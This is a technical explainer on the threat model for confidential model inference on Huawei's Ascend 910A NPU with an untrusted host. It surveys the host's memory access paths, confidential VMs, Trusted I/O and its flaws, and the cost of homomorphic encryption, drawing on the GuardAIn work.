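# Confidential model inference on an NPU whose host is untrusted: the threat model

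## How a model runs on an NPU, and who controls the machine around it

A neural processing unit (NPU) is a processor specialised for running neural networks. Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication, and an NPU performs many of these calculations in parallel. NPUs, graphics processors (GPUs) and similar chips are all called accelerators. In a data centre, the NPU usually sits on a separate card inside a server, which is called its host. The host has its own main processor, memory, operating system and drivers, and its administrators can change any of the software. The card cannot fetch a model or answer a user by itself, so its inputs and results pass through the host.

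Inference means running a trained model on new input. Confidential inference aims to do this without letting the machine's operator read the model or the user's data. This is difficult because an NPU normally computes on plaintext, or unencrypted data, and the host can normally access the memory that holds it.

Huawei's Ascend 910A is a useful chip for studying the problem because one research group has described both how software drives it and what a hostile host could do to it. *ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design for confidential inference on the 910A. A later version, *GUARDAIN*, by Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, appeared at the 2025 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE, 2025). Dhar's *Personal Webpage* gives "Ascend-CC" as the internal name of GuardAIn, so the two papers are one line of work and should not count as independent confirmation of each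 other. All four authors did the work at the Zurich research centre of Huawei, which makes the chip that their design trusts.

### The card and its software

The 910A has 32 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and connects to the host over PCIe, the standard expansion bus in servers. According to Dhar and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 language model takes up about half of that memory at 16 bits per parameter. A 13-billion-parameter model, still small by current standards, just fits, but the card runs out of memory once the input exceeds roughly 2,000 tokens (word fragments).

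Thirty-two "AI Cores" on the chip do the heavy matrix work. Four "AI CPUs", general-purpose Arm cores with built-in instructions for encryption, handle operations better suited to ordinary code. A separate control processor runs the NPU's firmware, the device's own low-level software. It starts a minimal Linux system on the card, initialises the other parts and manages the PCIe connection. The task scheduler, part hardware and part firmware, assigns work to the cores. An NPU card is therefore a small computer with an operating system separate from the host's.

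The rest of the software runs on the host. A developer writes the model in PyTorch or TensorFlow, the common frameworks for neural networks, and an adapter translates the framework's calls into calls to Huawei's software. The NPU runtime, the layer below the adapter, breaks the model into tasks and reserves NPU memory for them. A task is one command for the NPU, such as a matrix multiplication or a memory copy. The program that a task runs is called its operator binary and is compiled in advance for the NPU's cores. The driver, the lowest layer, is a set of modules inside the host's Linux kernel. It moves data by direct memory access (DMA), in which a device and memory exchange data without the main processor carrying out the transfer. It also sends instructions to the card and monitors its health.

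The runtime arranges tasks in a graph, since some depend on the results of others, and splits the graph into streams that the NPU can run in parallel. It can send each task as it becomes ready ("eager mode") or send the whole graph at once ("graph mode"). Dhar and colleagues argue that their analysis carries over to most large accelerators, including NVIDIA's GPUs, because these have converged on the same task-based pattern. They built and tested their prototype only on the 910A.

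The NPU does the arithmetic, but software on the host plans the work, which is what matters for security. That software chooses where in NPU memory each item goes and writes the list of work for the NPU.

### Two matrices, from PyTorch to the card and back

GuardAIn's running example multiplies two matrices, M1 and M2, and returns the product M3, which is about the smallest job that uses all of these parts. The entry of M3 in row *i* and column *j* is the sum over *k* of M1[*i*,*k*] × M2[*k*,*j*]. In PyTorch this takes three lines, two to place the inputs on the card and one to multiply them and bring the result back. Before anything runs, the runtime reserves five regions of NPU memory. The addresses below are the example's simplified ones, and the last column gives each region's typical counterpart in a language model.

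| Region | Address | Contents | Counterpart in a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator binary | 0x20 | The compiled multiplication program | The model provider's code for one operation |
| M1 | 0xf1 | First input | Numbers computed from the user's prompt |
| M2 | 0xf3 | Second input | The weights of one layer |
| M3 | 0xf5 | Result | Input to the next layer, or the final output |
| Workspace | 0xa0 | The operator's scratch space | Intermediate values that depend on both prompt and weights |

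The job takes three tasks. The first copies M1 and M2 from the host to their places on the card. The second runs the multiplication, and its entry consists mainly of the addresses of the operator binary, the inputs and the workspace. The third copies M3 back to the host.

The runtime writes these entries into the task buffer, a reserved region of NPU memory, and sends a command to execute them. The task scheduler then reads the first entry and passes it to an AI Core or an AI CPU. When the core finishes, the scheduler moves the entry to a completion queue and takes the next one, until the buffer is empty. The runtime on the host reads the completion queue to follow progress.

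A request to a chatbot follows the same route with many more tasks. Loading the model comes first and is slow. Dhar and colleagues report about 0.25 seconds for GPT-Neo, with 125 million parameters, and 26 seconds for Llama 3, with 8 billion. Services therefore load a model once and keep it in place. When a prompt arrives, software converts the text into tokens and the host copies them to the card. The NPU then runs every layer in order and produces a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. A further step turns the scores into probabilities, software picks a token, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. The weights stay in NPU memory for as long as the service runs, while each prompt occupies its region only briefly.

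In an ordinary deployment, someone who controls the host can read the weights, the prompt and the answer without attacking the NPU, because all three pass through the host's memory in plaintext. An attacker who controls the host has a reason to target the NPU's memory only after the owners of the model and the data have encrypted everything that crosses the host.

### Three parties with different secrets

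The white paper *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) distinguishes the model owner, the data owner and the provider of the computing service. GuardAIn has the same three parties.

The model provider owns the weights and often wants to hide the model's architecture as well. Training is expensive, and anyone who copies the weights avoids that expense. A company that has adapted an open model with its own confidential records also has reason to protect the adapted weights, since they may carry traces of those records. Protecting weights also matters for safety. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a report by the research organisation RAND that defines five levels of security for model weights. RAND strongly recommends confidential computing, where it is available, for the top two levels, which are meant for models with dangerous capabilities and for thieves with the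 resources of a state.

The data provider owns the input and wants to keep both input and output private, because prompts can contain medical details or business secrets. The cloud provider owns and runs the machine. It may rent out bare infrastructure on which a model provider builds a service, or it may offer the finished service, in which case it may also be the model provider.

The model provider, the data provider and the cloud provider each have reason to be wary of the other two. The model provider supplies the programs that process the user's data, and could write one that copies the input somewhere the model provider can later retrieve it. The data provider chooses the inputs and sees the outputs, and may be a competitor who wants the weights. The cloud provider can in principle access both the model and the data, but it has its own reason to give up that access, because customers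 with sensitive data may otherwise stay away.

Users can have reason to distrust the host even when the cloud provider is honest, because an intruder who gains administrator rights has the same powers as the rightful administrator. A test in 2026 showed that intrusions happen at companies that run AI models. HD Moore's team at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to AI services (Moore 2026, *Three breaches, endless leaks*). The prompts contained secrets that existed nowhere else, including fake keys to an empty Amazon cloud account. When somebody tries to log in with one of the keys, the researchers know which prompt that person has read (*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, 2026).

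The team found that intruders had broken into at least three providers. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, none of these providers knew until Dragos told them, and the earliest break-in dated to mid-July. Intermediaries had also read prompts and passed them to companies that should not have received them. Some of the affected requests carried a "zero data retention" flag, which asks the provider not to keep the prompt or the answer after processing.

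OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many such providers, responded on 22 November. It announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution. An endpoint is one provider's offer of one model. OpenRouter also said the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

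A used key proves that somebody read a prompt, but not where in the provider's systems they read it, so the Dragos test is not evidence of attacks on accelerator memory in particular. It bears on the more basic question of whether a user can rely on an operator's promise. A retention policy binds only the company that signs it, not an intruder, and in these cases the companies did not know they had an intruder.

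### Encryption at rest, in transit and in use

Encryption is the usual way to protect data from an untrusted carrier. Encryption at rest routinely protects stored files, such as weights on a disk, and encryption in transit routinely protects data on a network. Neither protects data while a processor works on it, because the processor needs the unencrypted numbers. Protecting data during processing is called protection "in use", and the technologies that attempt it are called confidential computing.

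Authenticated encryption hides data and also reveals tampering, which plain encryption does not necessarily do. GuardAIn uses AES-GCM, a standard method in which the sender encrypts the data with a secret key and computes a short tag. In GuardAIn, the tag adds 16 bytes to each operator binary. The receiver recomputes the tag with the same key and rejects the data if the two tags differ. A host that carries the encrypted data can refuse to deliver it, but cannot read it or alter it unnoticed.

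The package has to be opened somewhere. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area of a processor meant to keep code and data from the machine's operator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that the hardware makes a TEE's memory inaccessible even to the operating system's kernel and disables debugging features that would let an outsider watch or alter the computation. Intel's SGX protects part of a program this way, while AMD's SEV protects a whole virtual machine, which is then called a confidential VM. Both were designed for the host's main processor, and their protection does not automatically extend to an NPU on a separate card with its own memory.

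A TEE is of little use to a distant customer who cannot tell it from an imitation. Attestation is meant to solve this with a signed report that proves what the device is and which firmware or other code it runs. The device computes a fingerprint of its software as it starts and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The customer compares the fingerprint with the expected value before sending anything secret. Miller (2026) notes in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that outside auditors can also check attestation certificates later.

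Attestation identifies code but does not show that the code is secure. On 8 November 2026, an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, and gained the ability to run code on one of NEAR AI's inference servers. The company acknowledged in its *Security Incident Report* (2026) that the intruder could have observed users' requests on that server, including those in confidential mode. Miller adds that the providers OpenRouter removed apparently included Phala, which runs only TEE-based inference.

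### What the attacker controls

Dhar and colleagues draw an unusually strict trust boundary. They treat all hardware and software that the cloud provider supplies as untrusted, except the specific NPUs on which the model runs. The attacker therefore controls the host's main processor and memory, the operating system, the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), the NPU driver and runtime, PyTorch and the network. This is an active attacker, who can both read memory and issue commands to the NPU through the driver that the NPU depends on. Their 2024 preprint described the same attacker and the same exclusions.

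Most other designs rely on a trusted component on the host. NVIDIA's confidential computing for its H100 GPU, for instance, needs a confidential VM on the host's processor. The VM adds a second chip and a guest operating system to the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly and honestly for the protection to hold. Dhar and colleagues count only two earlier accelerator designs that need no trusted component on the host. One uses a reprogrammable chip and the other a Graphcore processor.

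Trusting the NPU means trusting its hardware security module, a protected unit on the chip that stores its keys. It also means trusting the firmware that runs the protections and the manufacturer that signs it. The design gives the whole card to one model and one data provider at a time, so it doesn't have to protect strangers sharing an NPU from one another. The paper lists this as a limitation, since small models could leave most of the card idle.

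The threat model excludes denial of service and side-channel attacks. The first exclusion is easy to accept, since whoever owns the machine can always unplug it. The second is harder to justify. A side channel is an indirect trace of a computation, such as the time it takes or the power it draws, from which an observer may infer something about the data. The host's operator, who is the attacker here, is best placed to measure such traces. Dhar and colleagues cite side-channel attacks as one reason not to rely on a TEE in the host's processor, yet they exclude these attacks for the NPU. Their security claims rest on an informal analysis, not a proof, and cover only an attacker who reads memory, changes it or sends commands.

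## What full memory access means

Dhar and colleagues describe their attacker as a host "with full memory access". On a real machine, this access consists of several separate paths, and a defence can close one while leaving the others open. The matrix M2 from the earlier example, which represents one layer's weights, is in the host's own memory before it reaches the card. Afterwards, the host can reach it through an address window or a DMA transfer, and possibly through the NPU's debugging and management tools. Other devices in the server can also use DMA.

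### The host's own memory

Model files, prompts and answers all pass through the host's RAM. The operating system's kernel can read and change all of that memory. If the model provider has rented a virtual machine, the hypervisor can also read and change that machine's memory.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer on AMD's confidential VMs, lists the other powers of a hostile hypervisor. The hypervisor chooses which physical memory backs each part of a guest's memory, and it can pause the guest, snapshot it or move it to another machine. A snapshot would include whatever the guest has left in RAM, such as a model file the runtime loaded hours earlier.

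With GuardAIn's end-to-end encryption, the host's RAM yields only ciphertext, meaning encrypted data, and the attacker has to turn to the card.

### BAR windows

The main processor controls a PCIe device by reading and writing certain addresses. When the machine starts, the host sets aside one or more ranges of its own addresses for the device, and the device's base address registers (BARs) record where each range begins. If the processor reads an address in one of these ranges, the request goes to the device instead of to RAM. *Thunderhammer* (Dumitru, Kennell and colleagues, 2025) explains that ordinary load and store instructions are enough to access the device this way. Privileged software on the host can therefore use these ranges, called BAR windows, much as it uses memory.

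Devices differ in what their windows expose. On NVIDIA's H100, a 16 MB window called BAR0 leads to the GPU's control registers, and other windows can lead to its memory. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, report that the host's administrators can freely read and change both the registers and the memory when the GPU is not in confidential mode. They don't need to queue a task on the GPU or issue a copy command. Confidential mode hides most of the registers and blocks the windows into protected GPU memory.

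Memory-mapped access matters less for data stored on the 910A. According to Dhar and colleagues, the host reaches that card's HBM only by DMA, although the driver still uses memory-mapped registers to send the card instructions.

### DMA and shared virtual memory

The driver starts a DMA transfer by writing the source address, destination address and length to the device's registers. The device then copies the data itself and signals the processor when it has finished. On the NPU, these copies are tasks in the queue. The task that returns M3 to the host identifies the matrix only by its address, 0xf5. If the host can write that entry freely, it can replace 0xf5 with the address of M2.

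Shared virtual memory makes the NPU's memory even easier to reach. Programs refer to memory by virtual addresses, and a page table translates each one into a physical address, the location in a memory chip. With shared virtual memory, the host and the device use the same virtual addresses. In an undergraduate thesis, *IOMMU Support for Virtual-Address Remote DMA in an ARMv8 environment*, Psistakis (2017) built the basic mechanism on an Arm-based board. The board's translation unit received a pointer to a running program's page table, through which a device could use any of the program's addresses without a separate mapping for each.

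Huawei's design makes NPU memory part of the host's virtual address space. A diagram by Dhar and colleagues shows 8 terabytes of addresses for the NPU and 256 terabytes for the host. The NPU's address range is far larger than the card's actual memory. Host software can refer to M2 by one of these addresses, and a DMA transfer then fetches or changes the contents.

The host runtime also sets up and manages the NPU's page table, so the untrusted host decides which parts of NPU memory it can reach. This is one reason GuardAIn serves only one customer per card. Dhar and colleagues write that sharing a card safely would require moving page-table management from the host to the NPU, with significant changes to the runtime.

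### DMA by another device

Network cards, storage controllers and other accelerators can also carry out DMA. If nothing checks their requests, a malicious or compromised device could reach all of the host's physical memory, according to Dumitru and colleagues. Boards sold for this purpose can read and change all system memory on a machine whose owner has disabled the IOMMU, the unit that normally restricts device access.

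Most research on rogue devices has considered an outsider who plugs something into another person's computer. The 2019 Thunderclap attack, for example, used a device on a Thunderbolt port, which carries PCIe traffic over a cable. The attack exploited mistakes in how operating systems configured the IOMMU and could expose secrets or run the attacker's code.

Thunderhammer works without a configuration mistake. It uses Rowhammer, a weakness of memory chips in which repeated access to one row of cells flips bits in neighbouring rows. The rogue device sends only permitted requests to its own region, but so quickly that bits flip outside that region. An off-the-shelf board that sent a request about every 117 nanoseconds flipped bits in older DDR3 memory. It failed on DDR4, which is designed to detect such access patterns and refresh the threatened rows. Dumitru and colleagues therefore built a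 device with precise control over timing, which flipped bits in DDR4 through both a PCIe slot and a Thunderbolt port.

The attack changes data without reading it. The initial tests ran with virtualisation switched off, and Dumitru and colleagues describe escaping an IOMMU's restrictions as possible in principle. A malicious administrator rarely needs such an attack, because whoever configures the host's IOMMU can give a device access to the target memory.

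A second card might also target the NPU directly, since PCIe lets one device address another's BAR window. The 910A card has a translation unit that handles all PCIe transfers between host and NPU. This unit should also stop transfers from another device, but Dhar and colleagues do not report testing that.

### Debugging and management interfaces

NPU manufacturers supply commands that inspect memory or time operations so that engineers can see what a program is doing. The host could use a memory inspection command to read M2 even after its DMA mappings were removed. In GuardAIn, the NPU's control processor therefore intercepts the host's commands and blocks those for debugging and profiling.

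Administrators also have management tools, some of which run on the host, while others work through the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that can control a server even when its operating system is off. Gu and colleagues assume that an attacker may use both kinds. The attacker may also install different GPU firmware, detach the GPU and reattach it, or reassign it from one confidential VM to another.

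Reassigning a card to another customer can expose the previous customer's data if it is still in the card's memory. On the H100, a security processor can reset the GPU, delete the session keys and wipe the memory before the rest of the machine can access it again. Gu and colleagues inferred this processor's role partly from NVIDIA's patents, since the company publishes little about it.

Replacing the firmware would give an attacker more power than any single debugging command, so the card must refuse firmware the manufacturer has not signed.

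### Two translation units

An input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) sits between devices and memory. Arm calls its version a system memory management unit (SMMU). *Beyond the Bermuda Triangle of Contention* (Costa, Martins and Pinto, 2025) describes how such a unit handles a device's request. The unit looks up the request's virtual address in tables for that device. If it finds a valid entry, it substitutes the physical address and lets the request through. An Arm SMMU identifies each device by a number called a StreamID.

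The unit also caches recent translations to save time. On the Arm-based board that Costa and colleagues tested, the cache nearest the devices held 64 translations. Software that removes a table entry must also clear any cached copy, or a device may keep using the old translation.

The host's IOMMU restricts devices' access to host memory, but not the host's access to the NPU. It does not check the main processor's reads of NPU memory through a BAR window, because those requests travel from host to device. The host's operating system or hypervisor also writes the IOMMU's tables, so a malicious host can add any entries it wants or turn the IOMMU off.

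Keeping the host out of NPU memory requires a check on the NPU's side of the connection. The 910A has several SMMUs on the card, including one for its PCIe module, but these are not enough because the host's runtime normally manages the NPU's page table. GuardAIn gives the card's control processor exclusive access to the NPU's SMMU, and only the NPU's task scheduler can call the functions that add or remove mappings. The host can still request that a model run, but it cannot regain access to a memory region at will.

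### What a confidential VM changes

A confidential VM removes much of the hypervisor's control over the host's own memory. In AMD's current version, SEV-SNP, the memory controller encrypts each guest's private memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives. The guest marks some pages (small blocks of memory, usually 4 KB) as shared to exchange data with the hypervisor and devices.

SEV and SEV-ES, AMD's two versions before SEV-SNP, hid the contents of a guest's memory but did not stop the hypervisor from tampering with it. The hypervisor could restore an old encrypted page, swap one page for another or overwrite a page with random bytes. SEV-SNP adds a table that records, for each physical page, which guest owns it and at which guest address it belongs. The hypervisor can still reassign a page, but the hardware then clears a flag that only the guest can set again. The guest's next access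 to the page causes a fault, and the guest should stop.

The host's IOMMU checks the same table. Asad and colleagues explain that without this step a hypervisor could use a device as a "confused deputy", a component that misuses its own authority on somebody else's behalf. The processor would stop the hypervisor from writing to a guest's private page, but the hypervisor could instruct a device to write there by DMA. With the check, the IOMMU allows DMA only to shared pages or the hypervisor's own. A device cannot select the guest's encryption key, so reading a private page this way would presumably return ciphertext, and the greater danger was that a write would corrupt the guest's data.

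The hypervisor can still configure the IOMMU's translations, but it can no longer use them to give a device access to private memory. This check does not protect the accelerator's memory, because AMD's trust boundary ends at the processor package.

Ordinary devices cannot reach private memory, so the guest exchanges data with them through a bounce buffer in shared memory. *CVM-Store* (2026), a paper on storage for confidential VMs, describes how the guest encrypts outgoing data and copies it to the buffer, where the device or hypervisor reads it. Incoming data arrives in the buffer, and the guest copies it into private memory before decrypting it. NVIDIA's confidential mode on the H100 works this way, with keys that the guest's driver and the GPU agree on in advance.

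### Trusted I/O and its flaws

Bounce buffers cost time because every transfer involves extra copying and encryption in software. Trusted I/O lets an approved device access a guest's private memory directly. It combines three standards, whose roles the 2025 preprint of *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* sets out:

- The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) authenticates the device and sets up a secure channel to it.
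- Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts the PCIe traffic and protects it against tampering.
- The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) governs how a device enters and leaves the guest's trusted environment.

The host first assigns a device to a confidential VM. A security manager inside the device then supplies the attestation over SPDM. If the guest accepts the device, the IOMMU lets it perform DMA to private pages. PCIe packets in this trusted traffic carry a mark.

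Trusted I/O alone does not keep the host out of an NPU. AMD's white paper on the technology describes two requirements. First, the guest must be able to establish trust in the device before the host admits the device, which AMD's hardware supports. Second, the device must sufficiently isolate the guest's data from any controls that host software can use. An accelerator that left its memory open to a BAR window or a debugging command would fail the second requirement, however well the link was encrypted.

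Adoption was still early in 2026. In June, Asad and colleagues described Trusted I/O as a feature of AMD's current processors that also needs support in the device and the guest. *CVM-Store*, from October, describes TDISP as not yet widely available commercially. The Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'tsm-for-6.19'* added device authentication and link encryption for AMD's version, but only skeleton support for TDISP. Kardashevskiy (2026), in *[PATCH kernel 0/9] PCI/TSM* submitted the next stage in February, in which the guest accepts a device after its configuration has been locked. Secure DMA and device attestation are planned for later stages. Gu and colleagues could not test Trusted I/O on their H100 machine, where it was disabled or unavailable.

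The CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (December 2025) describes three flaws in the link encryption standard. One lets an attacker reorder packets so that the receiver processes old data. Another lets an attacker inject a packet that the receiver mistakes for the answer to an earlier request. The third lets old packets remain after the encryption keys change. Exploiting any of them requires physical or low-level access to the link, which a malicious administrator may have.

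The note describes the harm as stale or corrupted data, and it lists AMD and Intel as affected and NVIDIA as not affected. Huawei is not among the 25 organisations listed. AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* rates the reordering flaw at 1.8 out of 10 (low severity), though the score includes a small possible effect on confidentiality. Manufacturers can fix the flaws by following an amendment to the standard, and users depend on them for updated firmware.

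GuardAIn avoids dependence on link encryption because its authentication tags travel with the data and reveal any change made on the PCIe link.

### A separate card compared with a shared chip

Some NPUs, such as those in phones and many small computers, share a chip and its memory with the main processor. M2 then does not have to cross PCIe. The host and the NPU read it from the same memory chips, and the host's kernel can reach it through an ordinary mapping in its own page table.

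Dhar and colleagues call this the more straightforward setting, since a designer does not have to protect a PCIe link or manage separate memories. It is harder, however, when the whole host is untrusted. The SMMU on such a chip checks requests from the NPU and other devices but does not restrict the main processor, whose access depends on page tables that the host controls. Keeping the host's kernel out requires another barrier, such as Arm's TrustZone, which divides the processor and its memory into a normal and a secure part. Some software on the host has to manage that barrier.

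Dhar and colleagues compare existing systems and list five designs for accelerators with an internal connection to the host, including Apple's Private Cloud Compute. All five trust some component on the host's side. A separate card, by contrast, has its own memory and its own interface to that memory, so it can enforce the memory boundary without the host's cooperation.

### Reading, writing and the grades of adversary

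An attacker may be able to read memory without being able to change it, or the reverse. A mapping in an ordinary machine usually allows both. SEV-SNP lets the hypervisor read a guest's encrypted pages, on the reasoning that ciphertext is useless to it, and checks only its writes. After researchers showed that patterns in the ciphertext revealed something about the data, newer AMD processors gained the ability to hide the ciphertext as well. Rowhammer alters memory that the attacker cannot read. So does DDRop, a circuit board inserted between a server's processor and its memory to make chosen writes disappear (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, *DDRop*, 2026).

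The host can steal model weights by reading them from memory, and it can corrupt the model's answers by writing to memory. Write access may also expose data that the host cannot read directly. For example, a host that can edit the NPU's task queue may be able to make the NPU copy M2 somewhere readable. A defence has to protect against both reads and writes by the host from the moment plaintext appears in NPU memory.

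The paths available to an adversary depend on its position. A malicious administrator can use all of them, and can also physically access the machine and replace hardware. Asad and colleagues point out that the company operating the hypervisor usually hosts the hardware too. SEV-SNP's threat model treats that company as untrusted when it operates the hypervisor, but assumes that it will not mount invasive physical attacks on the hardware it hosts. GuardAIn makes the stronger claim that encryption protects against a cloud provider with physical access, although it excludes side channels.

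Malware running on the host with root, the Linux administrator account, has nearly the same access through software. It can load its own driver, alter the host IOMMU's tables and send commands to the NPU. It normally cannot insert a circuit board, and whether it can reach the management controller depends on how the operator set up the server. It must also be running while the target data is in memory, which is harder to arrange for a short-lived prompt than for the weights.

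Root inside a rented virtual machine gives narrower control, which covers the accelerators assigned to that VM but not the hypervisor or other customers' machines. In NVIDIA's design, though, the confidential VM holds the customer's data and configures the GPU, so an intruder with root there is already inside the protected area. Gu and colleagues conclude that such a breach also defeats the GPU's protection.

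Another tenant (a different customer on the same server) has none of these paths by default. To attack the victim, it must either exploit a flaw to escape its own VM and take over the host, or share the accelerator with the victim. Sharing has led to real attacks. In GPUHammer, which Dumitru and colleagues cite, an ordinary GPU program flipped bits in an NVIDIA A6000's memory. GuardAIn rules out simultaneous sharing, so the remaining concern is that the next customer could read data left behind.

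The table assumes an ordinary card with plaintext in its memory, except where it names a protection.

| Adversary | Route | Reads, writes or both |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator, or malware with root on the host | The host's own RAM | Both |
| Administrator, or malware with root on the host | BAR window into the accelerator's registers or memory | Both |
| Administrator, or malware with root on the host | DMA through the driver, including shared virtual memory | Both |
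| Administrator, or malware with root on the host | DMA to host RAM by another device, with the host's IOMMU open | Both |
| Administrator, or malware with root on the host | Debugging commands that inspect NPU memory | Reads |
| Administrator | Replacement firmware, if the card accepts it | Both |
| Hypervisor facing an SEV-SNP guest | The guest's private pages in host RAM | Reads ciphertext at most |
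| Person with access to the PCIe link | Flaws in PCIe link encryption | Mainly writes, by substituting old or false data |
| Rogue device in a slot or port | Rowhammer against host RAM | Writes |
| Intruder with root inside a rented VM | The driver of the accelerator assigned to that VM | Both, on that accelerator |
| Another tenant on a shared GPU | Rowhammer against GPU memory | Writes |
| Another tenant on a separate accelerator | None without a further flaw | Neither |

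## Why decryption opens a window of exposure

End-to-end encryption stops the host from reading the weights in M2 on their way to the card. It does not help after they arrive, because the NPU has to decrypt M2 before it can multiply anything by it. Dhar and colleagues treat this as a problem in its own right. After decryption, they argue, nothing prevents a host with full memory access from reading or changing the model and the data. The argument has five steps:

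1. The NPU computes on plaintext.
2. The plaintext lies in the NPU's memory.
3. The host has a mapping to that memory.
4. Decryption does not remove the mapping.
5. The host can therefore read and alter what encryption protected until then.

The conclusion follows only if the first four statements are all true, so a defence can work by making any one of them false. Homomorphic encryption avoids plaintext during the computation, on-chip decryption keeps plaintext out of the memory, and locking removes the mapping. GuardAIn relies on locking, which Dhar and colleagues already proposed in their 2024 preprint.

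### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a server add or multiply two ciphertexts to get a ciphertext of the plaintexts' sum or product. The server can therefore run a model on an encrypted prompt and return an encrypted answer without holding the key. If an NPU worked this way, the host could read all of the NPU's memory and still not see the prompt.

Recent work on language models mostly uses a scheme called CKKS, which handles approximate numbers and packs up to 32,768 of them into one ciphertext at the usual settings. CKKS can only add, multiply and shift these numbers, so designers have to replace other functions, such as exponentials and square roots, with polynomials or repeated approximations. Each multiplication uses up some of a ciphertext's capacity for further multiplications, which the server must eventually restore with a computationally intensive operation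 called bootstrapping.

Homomorphic encryption works on real language models. Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, count 20 CKKS systems that have run a language model from end to end, with up to 8 billion parameters. Accuracy is not the main obstacle. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, replaced the Llama 3 functions that are hard to compute under encryption with polynomials and ran the modified model on plaintext. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose only from 12.67 to 12.79.

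Fully encrypted inference is slow, although processing times are falling quickly. On one H100, the fully encrypted version took 366 seconds to process a 128-token prompt. An adaptation of an earlier method had taken 1,652 seconds on the hardware that Fan and colleagues used. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.5 seconds for a prompt of the same length on one H100, and 25.3 seconds on eight. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) accepted inputs of up to 4,096 tokens by encrypting only the last 128, which helps when most of the input is public.

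These times cover only reading the prompt. Generating the answer is slower because the model produces one token at a time. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto et al., 2026) reported less than 100 seconds per token for Llama 3 8B on a GPU, but *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding et al., 2026) reimplemented that method on an A100 and measured 8 to 10 minutes. The two papers share three authors, so the gap probably reflects different implementations and settings rather than a dispute. *ROSETTA*'s own method took 5.2 to 6.8 minutes per token. At 5.2 minutes per token, a 100-token answer would take more than eight and a half hours.

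*LLM-Redactor* (2026) puts homomorphic inference of full language models at 10,000 to 100,000 times slower than plaintext inference. Custom chips could narrow the gap, but *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) notes that they depend on advanced manufacturing, which limits access. Dhar and colleagues reject homomorphic inference for their setting because of its overhead.

Even fast homomorphic encryption would not solve the whole problem. In Fan and colleagues' system, the server holds the weights in plaintext, and protecting the weights is explicitly out of scope. *Cachemir* and *ROSETTA* hide the weights from the user but not from the server. None of these systems protects a model provider's weights from an untrusted host. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) describes encrypting the weights when the model owner will not share them with the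 server. However, ordinary homomorphic arithmetic on two ciphertexts requires both to use the same key. A model provider and a data provider who distrust each other would need a more elaborate scheme in which neither could decrypt the other's secrets.

These systems also assume that the server is "honest but curious", meaning that it carries out the agreed computation and only tries to learn from what it sees. GuardAIn's threat model does not assume this of the host, which could run a different computation on the encrypted prompt. Homomorphic encryption alone would not reveal the substitution.

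With secret sharing, another way to hide data, the owner splits each number into two random-looking parts and gives one part to each of two servers, which compute on their parts and exchange messages. Neither server can reconstruct the number alone. In *FuseFSS* (2026), two GPUs ran a GPT-Neo model on 128 tokens in 5.1 seconds, exchanging 3.9 GB and using 65.7 GB of keys generated in advance. That time excludes realistic network delays. For BERT-base, a smaller model, the projected time rose from 1.1 to 9.9 seconds over a wide-area network. The protection also fails if the two servers pool their parts, which a cloud provider that runs both can easily arrange.

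Methods with less overhead split the model between a trusted machine and an untrusted accelerator. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) keeps part of the work in confidential VMs, and attempts to reconstruct prompts from the rest almost always failed. The design assumes that cloud providers will follow the protocol for economic and reputational reasons, which don't apply to an intruder with root on the host.

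For models of useful size, then, an NPU that answers at ordinary speed still has to compute on plaintext.

### Keeping plaintext on the chip

The NPU's HBM could hold only ciphertext if the chip decrypted each block on its way to a core and encrypted each intermediate result on its way out. A host with a mapping to the HBM would then read only ciphertext. Tessera, one design of this kind, decrypts on the chip.

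The existing hardware GuardAIn runs on is too slow to decrypt weights as they move from the memory to the cores. The memory inside the chip is far too small for a large model, so an NPU serving a single user has to read nearly all the weights from HBM again for every token it generates. According to You and colleagues, an H100's memory delivers 3.35 TB per second, enough to supply the 17.4 GB of Llama 3 8B in about 5 milliseconds. The AI CPUs on the 910A, which carry out GuardAIn's decryption, reach at most 6.1 GB per second and would need 2.9 seconds for the same data. These rates come from different chips, but they differ by a factor of about 550. Decrypting between the memory and the cores therefore needs dedicated circuits.

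NVIDIA also chose to have the H100 compute on unencrypted data in its HBM, even in confidential mode, and to rely on barriers that keep the host out.

Moving the plaintext onto the chip would still leave decrypted values in its caches and registers, so the device would have to block any debugging command that could inspect them. The device would also have to detect changes to the ciphertext in HBM, including the replacement of a block with an older one.

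### Why the host still has access after decryption

The host initially needs access to NPU memory to deliver the encrypted model. Decrypting M2 changes the bytes at address 0xf3, but the host can still reach that address because the translation table maps addresses regardless of what they contain.

GuardAIn saves memory by decrypting in place, so the plaintext weights overwrite the ciphertext at the same addresses. Without locking, the host could obtain the weights by repeating a read that had returned ciphertext before decryption. The host's runtime chooses the addresses and its command to execute the model starts the decryption, so an attacker controlling the host would know where and when to read.

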